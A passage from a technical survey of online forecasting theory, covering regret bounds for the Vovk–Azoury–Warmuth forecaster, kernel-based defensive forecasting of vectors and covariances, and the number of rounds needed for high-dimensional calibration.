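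Low regret is possible again in smoothed online learning, where a limit C = 1/σ restricts how far the adversary can concentrate the features. Chen and colleagues show that the VAW forecaster with no penalty then has regret of order √(nCT log T), whatever the scale of the features or weights. This bound grows much faster than log T.

### Infinitely many features and outcomes

A kernel can correspond to infinitely many features, which makes a bound proportional to the number of features n useless. The proof only requires a bound on ln det(I + K/λ), where K is the matrix of kernel values between all pairs of rounds. *Simple Projection-Free Algorithm for Contextual Recommendation with Logarithmic Regret and Robustness* (2026) bounds this quantity using an effective dimension, the sum of σ/(σ + λ) over the eigenvalues σ of K. Each eigenvalue adds nearly 1 to this sum if it is far above λ and almost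 nothing if it is far below.

Suppose the eigenvalues after 1,000 rounds are 500, 250, 125 and so on, and λ = 1. The effective dimension is 9.5 and the log-determinant is 33, compared with 79 for twenty ordinary features. If instead each round's features are unrelated to those of every other round, every eigenvalue is 1. The log-determinant is then 693, and it grows in proportion to T.

A larger λ limits the damage. If X = 1, then a_t/(1 + a_t) is at most 1/(λ + 1). With ‖W‖ and Y both at most c, setting λ = √T − 1 gives

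Regret ≤ c²(√T − 1) + c²√T = c²(2√T − 1).

For c = 1 and 10,000 rounds, that is 199. The bound holds even if both the features and the outcomes have infinitely many dimensions, as when a forecaster predicts tomorrow's electricity demand curve from a temperature curve. A linear rule that turns one curve into another is called a linear operator.

Raman, Subedi and Tewari (2023), in *Online Infinite-Dimensional Regression*, study which classes of linear operators allow low regret. They measure an operator by its singular values s_1, s_2, …, the factors by which it stretches inputs along its main directions. The Schatten p-norm is (Σ s_iᵖ)^{1/p}. At p = 2 it is the Frobenius norm, and as p goes to infinity it approaches the operator norm, the largest singular value.

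Their lower bound uses an adversary whose features point each round in a new direction, perpendicular to all earlier ones. The outcome is c or −c times another new direction, depending on a coin toss. Past rounds don't help predict the toss, so the forecaster loses at least c² per round on average. An operator chosen in hindsight can fit every toss, but with its Frobenius norm limited to c, it can stretch each of the T feature directions by only c/√T. It therefore loses c²(1 − 1/√T)² per round, and the forecaster's regret is at least c²(2√T − 1). This exactly matches the VAW bound above, so no method can do better in this case.

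If only the operator norm is limited, an operator can stretch every direction by c and fit every outcome perfectly, so regret is at least c²T and no method can learn the class. For norms between these two, Raman and colleagues prove that the best possible regret is of order T^{1−1/p}, which is T^{3/4} at p = 4. Operators that average a curve with a square-integrable weighting function have p = 2, so their best rate is √T. The best rate for p below 2 remained open, and they conjectured that some version of the VAW forecaster would achieve a faster rate than √T.

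*Sequential operator learning under dependent data* (2026) covers operators limited only in how much they can stretch a vector, but under easier conditions. It assumes that the outcomes come from one fixed operator plus random noise, and it measures the estimated operator's error in a weaker sense.

### When learning together helps

The VAW forecaster for vectors makes the same forecasts as d separate VAW forecasters. Sharing A_t saves computation, but the forecasts for one hospital don't use the outcomes at the others.

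Sharing data between hospitals can help a lot when they report at different times. Suppose 20 hospitals take turns reporting, each reports 50 outcomes between −1 and 1, and the comparison rule for each hospital is a constant. With λ = 1, separate forecasters have a combined logarithmic term of 20 × ln 51, or about 79. If one constant suits every hospital, a single forecaster for all the data reduces this term to ln 1,001, or about 6.9.

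If the best constants differ slightly between hospitals, the forecaster can split each one into a shared part and a hospital-specific part, and penalize the specific parts more heavily. With a penalty of 1 on the shared part and 50 on the specific parts, the logarithmic term is 20. If each hospital's constant is 0.1 away from the shared one, the penalty on the specific parts adds 10, so the total is about 30 plus the small penalty on the shared part.

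Cesa-Bianchi, Laforgue and colleagues (2021), in *Multitask Online Mirror Descent*, analyse this kind of sharing for general convex losses. In the basic version of their method, when one of N tasks receives an outcome, its weights take a gradient step and the weights of every other task move half as far in the same direction. Separate learning has a regret bound proportional to √(NT). With sharing, the bound is proportional to

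√(2T(1 + σ²(N − 1))),

where σ² is the variance of the best rules across tasks, relative to the square of the largest allowed rule. For 20 tasks, sharing reduces the bound by 68% if all the best rules are identical and by 46% if σ² = 0.1, but it is no better than separate learning once σ² reaches about 0.47. No algorithm can improve on the shared bound by more than a factor of four. A forecaster who doesn't know σ² can run several versions and combine them, which adds regret of order √(T log N).

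Their analysis doesn't extend to the faster logarithmic rates for curved losses. The gain also disappears if every task receives an outcome in every round, as in a vector forecast. An adversary can give all 20 hospitals the same outcome, so 20 reports contain no more information than one. Sharing one set of weights across all outcomes, as in the version of the VAW forecaster in *Logarithmic Regret for Adversarial Online Control* (2020), reduces the penalty but not the logarithmic term. If the outcomes have independent random errors, however, 20 simultaneous reports do contain more information than one, and pooling them can improve real forecasts.

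### What a good mean vector leaves out

Low squared-error regret concerns only the means. A vector of means, like a set of separate quantile forecasts, doesn't determine the spread of the outcomes' total, which depends on how the outcomes vary together.

Adding the squares and products of the outcomes to the vector supplies the missing variances and covariances, but for 50 states it increases the number of entries from 50 to 1,325. The logarithmic term only doubles, however, from 79 to 157 in the earlier example, because if the original vector has length at most 1, the new one has length at most √2. Since the individual products are tiny, the covariances can have large relative errors even when the total error is small. The forecasts can even imply a negative variance, because the forecast of a square can be less than the square of the forecast mean.

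Forecasts with low regret can also be consistently wrong in the same direction in a particular situation, such as on weekends. Giving the rules a weekend feature would expose that error, but adding features would not expose every error. As with quantiles, a forecaster can be too low in every round and still have negative regret, so detecting such errors requires bias tests that examine the forecasts themselves.

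## How can vector forecasts pass a large family of bias tests?

Defensive forecasting works for vectors much as it does for quantiles, and the average bias again shrinks as 1/√T for every test in a family that may be infinite. However, vector forecasts can be harder to compute, because the step that only requires searching for a change of sign when forecasting a single number can become as hard as solving a game with several players.

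A test function f for vectors takes the features and the forecast and returns d weights, one for each coordinate of the error. The forecasts pass if

Σ (y_t − p_t)·f(x_t, p_t)

grows more slowly than T for every f in the class. The dot stands for multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. Dwork and colleagues call this guarantee vector-valued indistinguishability.

For admissions at 20 hospitals, the test (1, 0, …, 0) detects forecasts that are too high or too low on average at the first hospital. The test (1, 1, …, 1) does the same for total admissions, and multiplying it by 1 at weekends and 0 otherwise restricts the check to weekends. Tests can also depend on the forecast itself, as with f(x, p) = p, which shows whether large forecasts tend to be too large. A forecaster who is too low in every round can have negative regret but still fails the test (1, 1, …, 1).

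### Matrix-valued kernels

For quantiles, the kernel is a number that measures how much a past error should count today. For vectors, it must also measure how much an error at one hospital should count at another, so it is a d × d matrix. For a list of tests f_1, f_2, …, the kernel is

K((x, p), (x′, p′)) = Σ f_j(x, p) f_j(x′, p′)ᵀ,

where each product of a column and a row is a matrix. As before, each listed test has norm at most 1 in the kernel's function space.

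Suppose there are two hospitals, A and B, and three tests: (1, 0) for A, (0, 1) for B and (1, 1) for the total. The kernel is then the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). If past outcomes exceeded the forecasts by 3 in all at A and fell short by 1 at B, multiplying the kernel by (3, −1) gives (5, 1). Both numbers are positive, so both forecasts should go up. B's forecast should rise even though its past forecasts were too high by 1, because the forecasts of the total were too low by 2. Without the test for the total, the kernel would be the identity matrix, the result would be (3, −1), and B's forecast would need to go down.

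An ordinary kernel k times the identity matrix is the simplest choice for an infinite family of tests. Its function space contains every list of d functions from k's space, and the squared norm of a list is the sum of the squared norms of its entries.

### The Vector Any Kernel algorithm

Let V_j be the running total of (y − p)·f_j over the past rounds. In round t, the algorithm of Dwork and colleagues adds up the tests, each weighted by its total:

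S_t(p) = Σ V_j f_j(x_t, p) = Σ_{s<t} K((x_t, p), (x_s, p_s))(y_s − p_s).

This is a list of d numbers that depends on the forecast p under consideration. The algorithm then picks a forecast p_t from the set Y of possible outcomes, which must be convex and bounded, such that

(y − p_t)·S_t(p_t) ≤ 0 for every y in Y.

A condition of this form is a variational inequality. It holds if S_t(p_t) is zero, or if p_t is on the boundary of Y and no outcome lies further than p_t in the direction of S_t(p_t).

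As an example, let the outcomes be the shares of beds occupied at hospitals A and B, and let the tests be (1, 0), (0, 1) and p. If their totals so far are 3, 2 and −5, then

S_t(p) = (3, 2) − 5p,

which is zero at p = (0.6, 0.4), so that is the forecast. If the first total were 6, the first entry of S_t would be positive even at a forecast of 1. The algorithm would then forecast that A will be full, which no outcome can exceed. As with quantiles, the tests must include the forecast itself, or the algorithm would nearly always choose a point on the edge of Y.

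The proof follows the sum of squared totals, as it does for quantiles. After round t, this sum is

Σ V_j² + 2(y_t − p_t)·S_t(p_t) + (y_t − p_t)ᵀK_t(y_t − p_t),

where K_t is the kernel between the round's own input and itself. The algorithm keeps the middle term from being positive. If Y has diameter D and K_t never stretches a vector by more than a factor B, the last term is at most BD². The sum is therefore at most BD²T after T rounds, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

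|Σ (y_t − p_t)·f(x_t, p_t)| ≤ ‖f‖ · D · √(BT)

for every f in the function space. Dwork and colleagues use D for the squared diameter, so their bound reads ‖f‖√(BDT).

The bound depends on the number of outcomes, d, only through the norms and the diameter. If outcome vectors have length at most 1 and K is the identity matrix, the average bias in any one coordinate is at most 0.02 after 10,000 rounds. The test for the sum of 20 coordinates has norm √20, so its bound is 0.09.

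Unlike the quantile version, this theorem doesn't require outcomes to come from Lipschitz distributions. The error y − p changes smoothly with the outcome, so an adversary gains nothing by placing an outcome just above a forecast. If the kernel is continuous, the forecast can also be deterministic, and the adversary may see it before choosing the outcome.

*An Efficient Black-Box Reduction from Online Learning to Multicalibration* (2026) offers another view of the algorithm, as follow-the-regularised-leader, a standard online learning method, applied to the choice of test. Among all tests of norm 1, the one with the largest accumulated bias is proportional to S_t. In each round, the forecaster in effect finds the test that the past forecasts fail worst, then picks a forecast that can increase that test's accumulated bias only through the last term in the sum.

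### Squared-error regret from the same guarantee

Low squared-error regret follows from a single identity. For any comparison forecast h,

‖p − y‖² − ‖h − y‖² = 2(y − p)·(h − p) − ‖h − p‖² ≤ 2(y − p)·(h − p).

Summing this over all rounds shows that the regret against a rule h(x) is at most twice the sum for the test f(x, p) = h(x) − p. To cover a linear rule h(x) = Wx, the function space must therefore contain the test Wx − p.

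The choice of kernel affects the bound. With the kernel (x·x′ + p·p′)I, where I is the identity matrix, the test p has norm √d because each coordinate of p counts as a separate function. With the kernel (x·x′)I + pp′ᵀ, p is a single test of norm 1, and the norm of Wx − p is at most √(‖W‖² + 1) in any dimension. If features, outcomes and W all have size at most 1, the regret with this kernel is at most 8√T.

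That is 253 after 1,000 rounds, compared with about 80 for the Vovk–Azoury–Warmuth forecaster with 20 features. The Vovk–Azoury–Warmuth regret grows only as log T, but the inequality used here drops the term −‖h − p‖², which provides the curvature that makes logarithmic regret possible. Vovk–Azoury–Warmuth is the better choice for a forecaster who cares only about squared error. The kernel method is useful when the same forecasts also need to pass other tests, such as those for weekends or totals.

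### Why the forecast can be hard to compute

If S_t is continuous, a suitable forecast always exists. The rule that moves each forecast p to the point of Y nearest to p + S_t(p) maps Y continuously into itself, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem it leaves some point unmoved. At that point, S_t is either zero or points outwards, as the algorithm requires. The theorem doesn't provide a practical way to find the point.

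In the example with two hospitals, finding it was easy because each entry of S_t depended on only one forecast. Now replace the kernel with (1 + p·p′) times the identity matrix, which adds tests such as whether errors at A are related to the forecast for B. Then

S_t(p) = e + Ep,

where e is the total of past errors and E is a d × d matrix that can link every forecast to every other. Zhang, Anagnostides and colleagues (2025), in *Expected Variational Inequalities*, report that solving a variational inequality is intractable even when S is linear like this and the solution may be off by a fixed amount, under standard assumptions about computational complexity.

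The reason is a link to game theory. Suppose two players each choose probabilities for their actions. Let p list all these probabilities, and let S(p) list each action's expected payoff given the other player's choice. Then (y − p)·S(p) ≤ 0 for every y means that neither player can gain by changing probabilities, which is the definition of a Nash equilibrium. A fast method for all linear variational inequalities would therefore also find Nash equilibria quickly. Dwork and colleagues note that efficient methods exist when S is monotone, but a forecaster's past errors need not produce such a function.

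### Randomising the forecast

Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Defensive Generation*, get around the problem by drawing the forecast from a distribution over Y and requiring the inequality only on average:

E[(y − p)·S_t(p)] ≤ ε for every y in Y,

where ε is a tolerance. This is an expected variational inequality. Zhang and colleagues proved that an algorithm can solve it in time polynomial in d and in log(1/ε), even if S is discontinuous.

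Suppose that, for two hospitals with forecasts between 0 and 1,

S(p) = (p_B − ½, ½ − p_A).

The point (½, ½) solves the original inequality. None of the four corners does, because at each corner S points along an edge towards the next corner. But a forecaster who picks a corner at random solves the expected version exactly, since the four values of S cancel and (y − p)·S(p) averages zero for every y.

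In this example the average of the corners solves the original problem, but averaging can't always work, or the original problem would be easy too. The example also has a drawback, which is that every possible forecast has each hospital either full or empty, whereas the quantile algorithm draws from two points so close together that the choice hardly matters. Publishing the average instead would preserve all the guarantees for tests that ignore the forecast and would never increase the expected squared error, but it could break the guarantees for tests that use the forecast.

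The earlier proof needs only small changes. The adversary must choose the outcome before the draw, and the bound applies to expected errors. The middle term now adds up to 2ε per round, so the sum of squared totals is at most (BD² + 2ε)T. The tolerance therefore doesn't have to shrink over time. With ε = BD²/2, the bound is

‖f‖ · D · √(2BT),

only 41% larger than with an exact solution. Farina and Perdomo, who use D for the diameter, state this bound with a tolerance of BD², but they count the middle term once instead of twice, so the bound needs half that tolerance.

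### Two ways to find the distribution

The simpler method runs gradient ascent inside each round, before the forecaster announces anything. It starts from any point p_1 in Y and repeatedly moves from p_k to p_k + ηS_t(p_k), returning to the nearest point of Y if necessary. By the usual regret bound for gradient methods, after K steps

(1/K) Σ (y − p_k)·S_t(p_k) ≤ DL/√K for every y in Y,

where L is the largest possible length of S_t. The left side is the average of (y − p)·S_t(p) over the points visited, so the forecaster can draw one of them at random. In the example with the corners, the points would keep circling (½, ½) without settling there, but only their average behaviour matters.

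Because S_t adds up past errors, L can be as large as tBD. Reaching the tolerance BD²/2 therefore takes 4t² steps, which is about 530,000 in round 365 and 65 million in total over the first 365 rounds.

The second method, which Zhang and colleagues call "ellipsoid against hope", starts with a search that is bound to fail. It looks for a point z in Y such that (z − p)·S_t(p) is positive for every p in Y. No such point exists, because the product is zero when p = z. The ellipsoid algorithm searches for it anyway, as follows:

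1. Start with an ellipsoid that contains Y, and look at its centre.
2. If the centre is outside Y, discard a half of the ellipsoid that contains no points of Y.
3. If the centre c is in Y, record it, and keep only the half where (z − c)·S_t(c) is positive.
4. Enclose what remains in a smaller ellipsoid and repeat until almost nothing is left.

Together, the recorded centres rule out nearly every z. By Farkas' lemma, a result on linear inequalities, some set of weights on the centres therefore satisfies the expected inequality up to the tolerance. A convex optimisation finds those weights. In one dimension, an ellipsoid is an interval, and this procedure is the halving search for a change of sign.

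In theory, the ellipsoid method is much faster than gradient ascent when the forecaster wants a small average bias. With a finite number of features, Farina and Perdomo show that the total time to reach an average bias of δ grows as δ⁻⁶ with gradient ascent and about δ⁻² with the ellipsoid method. Halving the bias therefore takes 64 times as long with gradient ascent and about 4 times as long with the ellipsoid method. For general kernels, the factors are 4,096 and 16.

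Zhang and colleagues nevertheless call the ellipsoid method slow in practice. Each step multiplies the ellipsoid's volume by about 1 − 1/(2d), which is only a slight reduction when d is large. The means and covariances of 50 states make up 1,325 numbers, so d = 1,325 and halving the ellipsoid's average width takes about 2.4 million steps. With the loose tolerance above, gradient ascent needs fewer steps than that in each of the first 780 rounds.

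### Forecasting covariances

To forecast covariances along with means, Farina and Perdomo extend the outcome y with all squares and products y_i y_j. The forecast is then a pair (v, Q), where v is the vector of means and Q is the matrix of expected products. The implied covariance matrix is Q − vvᵀ. A planner can calculate the variance of the total for a group of states by adding up the entries whose row and column are both in the group.

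The method rules out negative variances by forecasting only pairs (v, Q) that some real distribution could have. If outcome vectors have length at most 1, these are exactly the pairs for which the diagonal of Q sums to at most 1 and no weighted sum of the coordinates has negative variance under the covariance matrix Q − vvᵀ. Both conditions are easy to check, as the algorithms for expected variational inequalities require.

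The tests that use the forecast are also useful here. Suppose that, on average, the forecasts of y_i y_j are correct and the errors y_i − v_i are unrelated to the forecasts v_j, for every pair of states. Expanding the product of two errors gives

(y_i − v_i)(y_j − v_j) = y_i y_j − v_i y_j − v_j y_i + v_i v_j,

and its average is the average of Q_ij − v_i v_j. The forecast covariances therefore match the covariances of the actual errors. In particular, the average squared error in each state equals the average variance that the forecaster stated for it. Without those tests, the means and products could both be correct on average while the stated variances were wrong.

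The last step turns (v, Q) into a complete distribution for simulating outcomes. It starts at v and moves in both directions along each principal axis of the covariance matrix until it reaches the edge of the region. It then weights these end points and v to produce the right mean and covariances. For 50 states, the distribution has at most 101 possible outcomes.

For a single quantity between −1 and 1 with mean 0.2 and variance 0.24, this method produces a 75% chance of exactly 0.2, a 15% chance of 1 and a 10% chance of −1. The quantiles of such a distribution shouldn't be used as forecasts. If the quantity is rainfall, for example, −1 is impossible. The distribution passes the tests because they depend only on means and products. The method guarantees only that simulated outcomes are, on average, indistinguishable from real ones under these tests.

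Tests can look at more than this for simpler outcomes. If the outcome is one of several categories, the forecast already lists every category's probability, so the tests can use all of them. For one bounded number, Farina and Perdomo add higher powers of the outcome and use a different procedure to find a distribution that matches them. In their example of students' test scores, the averages of several powers are correct in every subgroup that a decision tree of depth r can define from n yes-or-no features. But the bound on the total error over T students is of order nʳ√T. Scores are at most 1, yet with 20 features and depth 3, the average error is guaranteed to be below 1 only after 64 million students, ignoring constants.

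### Which statistics can be calibrated

Forecasting the variance directly does not work, because even perfect forecasts of it can fail a calibration test. Noarov and Roth (2023) recount an example in *The Scope of Multicalibration*. On half of all days the outcome is certain to be 0, on the other half it is certain to be 1, and a feature shows which kind of day it is. The true variance is 0 every day, so a perfect forecaster always reports 0. But over all the days with a forecast of 0, half the outcomes are 0 and half are 1, so their variance is 0.25.

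A calibration test pools the rounds that share a forecast. Perfect forecasts of a statistic can therefore pass only if mixing distributions with the same value of that statistic always produces a distribution with that value. Means and quantiles satisfy this condition. For example, if two distributions each have a 10% chance of exceeding 100, so does any mixture of them. Variances don't satisfy it, because differences between the distributions' means add to the variance of the mixture.

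Noarov and Roth prove that, under mild technical conditions, a continuous statistic can be calibrated if and only if it is elicitable. A statistic is elicitable if some loss function has its smallest expected value when the forecast equals the statistic. Squared error is such a loss for the mean, and pinball loss is one for a quantile. To see one direction, suppose the same forecast minimizes the expected loss under two distributions. It also minimizes the expected loss under any mixture of them, because that loss is a weighted average of the two expected losses.

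The second moment is elicitable because it is the mean of y². Rounds that share both a mean and a second moment also share a variance, so a forecaster can calibrate the mean and variance together. In the example, the correct pairs of mean and second moment are (0, 0) on one kind of day and (1, 1) on the other, so a test no longer pools the two kinds of day.

The same approach works for some other measures of risk. The expected shortfall is the average outcome beyond a quantile, such as mean admissions on the worst tenth of days. It can't be calibrated alone, but Noarov and Roth show that it can be calibrated together with the quantile. Likewise, *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties* (2026) treats the average distance from the mean as a second forecast that depends on the forecast of the mean.

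### Rain in 50 states

Farina and Perdomo illustrate their method with daily rainfall in all 50 US states. They choose units in which the vector of 50 amounts never has length above 1. The kernel, (x·x′ + p·p′) times the identity matrix, allows three kinds of tests:

- whether errors in a state's mean are related to a weighted sum of the weather features;
- whether errors in the product for two states are related to such a sum;
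- whether errors in a state's mean are related to a weighted sum of the forecast means.

The extended outcomes lie in a region of diameter at most √8. If the feature vector has length at most 1, then B is at most 3, because the forecast means and products can add up to 2 more. For weights of length 1, the average bias is therefore at most

√8 × √(2 × 3/T) = 4√(3/T).

This bound is 0.36 after a year, and it falls to 0.01 only after 480,000 days, or about 1,300 years. The whole outcome vector has length at most 1, so a bias of 0.36 in one state is very large. If it always rained equally in every state, no state's amount could exceed 0.14, and the products would be at most 0.02. Someone who forecast no rain anywhere every day would then stay within the bound on the means for the first 2,400 days and within the bound on the products for 120,000 days.

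The guarantee is weaker still for totals. The square of the national total combines 1,275 squares and products, and its test has norm 70. After a year, the average bias could be as large as 25 for the squared total, which can't exceed 50.

### What the bound is worth to a forecaster

Farina and Perdomo don't test their method on data, and Dwork and colleagues don't test their vector algorithm on data either. So we have no direct evidence of how large the biases are in practice, how widely the random forecasts scatter, or how long the computation takes with 1,325 numbers.

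The biases are likely to be much smaller than the bound, which assumes that every error is as large as the region allows. The proof also gives a bound that uses the actual errors. If the error vector for means and products typically had length 0.2, and the forecaster solved each round's problem almost exactly, the rain bound after a year would be 0.018 instead of 0.36. The loose tolerance of BD²/2, which is 12 here, would raise it to 0.26. A tolerance of 0.06 would give 0.026, but gradient ascent would then need 21 billion steps on day 365. A method whose running time depends only on the logarithm of the tolerance would therefore be preferable.

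A forecaster also doesn't have to rely on a bound for rounds that are already over. The largest total bias that any test of norm 1 could find in them is

√(Σ_t Σ_s (y_t − p_t)ᵀ K((x_t, p_t), (x_s, p_s)) (y_s − p_s)),

which one can calculate from the record, at least when the forecasts weren't random. If this number is small, the forecasts have passed every test in the family, however pessimistic the theorem was. What the theorem adds is an assurance, before the first round, that no sequence of outcomes can make the number grow faster than √T.

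Farina and Perdomo, citing a lower bound by Vovk, say that rate is the best possible. Even if the outcomes were random draws from the forecast distributions, chance alone would produce total biases of order √T. The constant in the guarantee is much larger than the one due to chance, however. If rainfall in a state had a standard deviation of 0.05 around a perfect forecast, chance would typically cause an average bias of 0.0026 after a year, less than a hundredth of the guaranteed bound of 0.36.

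Passing the tests also doesn't make forecasts accurate, since repeating the previous outcome can be enough to pass. Perdomo and Recht stress that guarantees of this kind are separate from the belief that the past resembles the future. The algorithm corrects past errors whether or not they are useful for predicting tomorrow's outcome. Correcting them tends to improve the forecasts if the features and tests capture something real about the weather. Otherwise, the errors still cancel on average, but each forecast may be far from the outcome.

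The family of tests misses errors that cancel between January and July unless a feature distinguishes the seasons, and the bounds are again weak for tests of a narrow range of forecasts. Full calibration is stricter because the errors must cancel at every forecast value separately. *Instance-Adaptive Online Multiclass Multicalibration* (2026) reports that when forecasts of the probabilities of d + 1 categories must also be calibrated within subgroups, the worst-case total error grows as T^{(d+1)/(d+2)}, apart from logarithmic factors. With 51 categories, that is T^{0.98}, compared with √T for the kernel tests.

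## Why does full calibration of vector forecasts take so many rounds?

Full calibration takes so many rounds because errors must cancel separately for every forecast vector. With many outcomes, each vector may come up too rarely for chance errors to average out.

To measure calibration, group the rounds by forecast. If the forecast is p in n_p rounds, and the average outcome in those rounds is ν_p, the calibration error is

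(1/T) Σ n_p ‖ν_p − p‖,

where the sum runs over all the forecasts used. Forecasts are ε-calibrated if this error is at most ε. For d yes-or-no events, such as rain in each of d cities, the usual distance ‖·‖ is the largest difference in any coordinate. For one event with d possible categories, it is the sum of the absolute differences. Suppose the forecast for two cities is (0.3, 0.6) on 100 days, and rain falls on 35 of those days in the first city and 52 in the second. The averages are 0.35 and 0.52, so the distance for this group is 0.08.

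*High-Dimensional Online Calibration from Harmonic Weights* (Fishelson and Mohri, 2026) notes that the calibration error equals the largest average bias that any bounded test of the forecast can detect, however abruptly the test changes. But the kernel guarantee for vectors covers only tests of limited norm. In Dawid's example, the event happens exactly when the forecast is below 0.5. Every deterministic method then has a calibration error of at least 0.5, even if its forecasts pass all smooth tests.

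The forecaster therefore has to randomise. Most of the results below weight each forecast by its announced probability, but similar rates hold when the forecaster draws a single forecast per round.

### The grid method

Foster and Vohra gave the first calibrated method in the 1990s. It restricts forecasts to a grid and keeps swap regret low under squared error. Over the n_p rounds with forecast p, the best single replacement for p is the average outcome ν_p, and switching to it lowers the total squared error by n_p‖ν_p − p‖², where ‖·‖ is the Euclidean norm. So if swap regret is low, every frequently used forecast must be close to its average outcome.

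Full calibration takes many rounds because the grid of forecasts has so many points. A grid with a point within 0.1 of every possible forecast needs five values per coordinate (0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9), which makes 25 points for two cities and about 95 trillion for twenty. Over n rounds with the same forecast, chance alone causes a total error of order √n. If T rounds are spread evenly over N points, the average error is about √(N/T), so reaching an error of ε takes about N/ε² rounds, or about 10¹⁶ for twenty cities at ε = 0.1. *High dimensional online calibration in polynomial time* (Peng, 2025) gives the general requirement as (1/ε)^{Θ(d)} rounds, which is exponential in the number of coordinates d.

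### Forecasting from recent frequencies

Peng avoided the grid when the outcome is one of d categories. His forecaster picks at random among several simple forecasters, each of which uses the frequency of each category in a recent window as its forecast.

Suppose there are 1,000 days and three such forecasters. The first updates every 100 days and uses all the data so far. The second starts over every 100 days and updates every 10. The third starts over every 10 days and updates daily. On day 537, the first reports the frequencies for days 1–500, the second for days 501–530 and the third for days 531–536, each mixed with a small weight on the uniform distribution.

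Any one of these forecasters can do badly. If the first 500 days are all dry and the rest all wet, the first forecaster is wrong for a long time after the change, while the third recovers within days. Peng uses entropy to prove that they can't all do badly. Entropy is 0 when one category always occurs and ln d when all d categories are equally common. If the forecasts at one level are poor, the shorter periods must differ from one another, so their average entropy is lower than the entropy of the longer period containing them. The drop is at least about half the average squared error at that level. Entropy can fall by at most ln d in total, so the squared error averaged over L levels is at most about 2 ln d/L.

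An error of order ε therefore takes (ln d)/ε² levels. Each level multiplies the number of rounds by 1/ε⁴, so the total is d^{O(1/ε²)}, apart from a logarithmic factor in the exponent. For any fixed ε, this is polynomial in d. Each forecast is also easy to compute, since it is an average.

Peng also proved that at least d^{Ω(log(1/ε))} rounds are necessary, even if the forecaster learns the true probabilities before each round. His adversary picks a category at random for each period and makes it common during that period. Forecasts that report the true probabilities therefore keep changing, and each appears too few times for chance errors to cancel. Reusing an old forecast would increase the number of rounds that share it, but it would put probability on the wrong category.

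### General outcomes and swap regret

*High-Dimensional Calibration from Swap Regret* (Fishelson, Golowich and colleagues, 2026) showed that a nearly identical algorithm works for any bounded convex set of outcomes and any way of measuring distance. The proof replaces squared error with other losses for which the average outcome is still the best forecast, then applies a recent method for reducing swap regret. The algorithm does not depend on which loss the proof uses.

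The number of rounds is exp(ρ/ε²), apart from constants and logarithms in the exponent, where ρ depends on the set and the distance. For d categories, ρ is ln d, which gives Peng's result. For vectors of length at most 1 under ordinary distance, ρ is a constant, so the number of rounds doesn't depend on d. But for d yes-or-no events, ρ is of order d, and the bound is worse than the grid's.

The link to swap regret also produces a lower bound. Someone who always takes the best action according to calibrated forecasts has low swap regret, so known limits on swap regret apply to calibration too. For d categories, Fishelson and colleagues prove that an error below ε takes more than

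exp(c · min{d^{1/14}, ε^{−1/6}})

rounds, for some small constant c. When d is large enough, the number of rounds must therefore grow exponentially in a power of 1/ε.

### Harmonic weights

In October 2026, Fishelson and Mohri reduced the upper bound to d^{O(1/ε)} for both categories and yes-or-no events. For vectors of length at most 1, the bound is exp(O(1/ε)).

After each round, their algorithm stores a weighted average of all outcomes so far, with weights proportional to 1, 1/3, 1/5 and so on, starting from the latest. It then draws the next forecast at random from the stored averages, using the same weights. For example, if it rains on days one and three but not on day two, the stored averages are 1, 0.25 and 0.78. The forecast for day four is 0.78 with probability 65%, 0.25 with probability 22% and 1 with probability 13%.

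Each stored average summarises earlier outcomes, and calibration compares it with the later outcomes that occur when the algorithm uses it again. Before normalisation, the later outcomes enter the error with weights 1, 1/3, 1/5, …, and the earlier ones enter with the same weights and a minus sign. The weights on each side add up to about ½ ln T, but the two sides largely cancel. The remainder is on average at most a constant for vectors of length at most 1, and at most order ln d for categories or yes-or-no events. Dividing by the total weight, ½ ln T, gives an average error of order 1/ln T or ln d/ln T, respectively. Other weights could improve the key quantity in this proof by at most a constant factor.

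The table shows the bounds for 50 categories and an error of 0.1. In the exponents, all constants are set to 1 and logarithmic factors are left out.

| Result | Formula | Rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Grid method | (1/ε)^d | 10⁵⁰ |
| Peng, upper bound | d^{1/ε²} | 10¹⁷⁰ |
| Fishelson and Mohri, upper bound | d^{1/ε} | 10¹⁷ |
| Peng, lower bound | d^{ln(1/ε)} | 8,000 |
| Fishelson and colleagues, lower bound | exp(min{d^{1/14}, ε^{−1/6}}) | 4 |

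The best upper and lower bounds are still very far apart. The grid still needs fewer rounds when the error must be very small. At ε = 0.01, for example, it needs 10¹⁰⁰ rounds, while harmonic weights need 10¹⁷⁰. The last lower bound matters for the theory because it grows fastest in 1/ε, but with these constants it exceeds Peng's only for errors below about 10⁻²³.

The missing constants can be large. For vectors of length at most 1, Fishelson and Mohri's proof bounds the average error after T rounds by 28.3/ln T. This bound falls below 1 only after about 2 trillion rounds, while always forecasting the centre of the region gives an error of at most 1.

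Calibration can take fewer rounds when the data are simpler. *Instance-Adaptive Online Multiclass Multicalibration* considers outcomes with many categories whose underlying probabilities vary in only s dimensions. With 51 categories and s = 2, reaching an error of 0.1 takes about 510,000 rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, and this includes calibration within subgroups. A matching lower bound shows that the rate is nearly the best possible.

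### Unbiased forecasts where decisions change

Most users don't need full calibration. Fishelson and Mohri give the example of a planner who earns $100 from a picnic if it stays dry, loses $900 if it rains, and gets nothing by cancelling. The planner should hold the picnic when the chance of rain is below 10%.

Suppose the forecast is 2% on 50 days and 8% on another 50, so the planner expects five wet days and a profit of $5,000. If all five wet days have a forecast of 2%, the forecasts are badly calibrated, since rain fell on 10% of those days and on none of the others. But the planner still earns the expected 95 × $100 − 5 × $900 = $5,000. If it had rained on 12 of the 100 days, the planner would have lost $2,000 and would have done better to cancel every time. The difference between expected and actual profit depends only on the total forecast error over the days with a picnic. The planner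 therefore needs forecasts that are correct on average over the days when they lead to a picnic and, separately, over the days when they lead to a cancellation.

*High-Dimensional Prediction for Sequential Decision Making* (Noarov, Ramalingam and colleagues, 2023) turns this into a general method. The forecaster lists M events, each defined by the features and the forecast, such as "the forecast leads this planner to hold the picnic". For each event, the forecaster aims to make every coordinate of the forecast unbiased over the rounds in which that event occurs.

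The algorithm tracks upward and downward bias separately for every event and coordinate, which makes 2dM running totals. In each round, it does the following:

1. Give each total a weight, with more weight on those that have grown most.
2. Find a distribution over forecasts for which the weighted sum of the totals can rise by at most 1/t on average, whatever the outcome.
3. Draw the forecast from that distribution.

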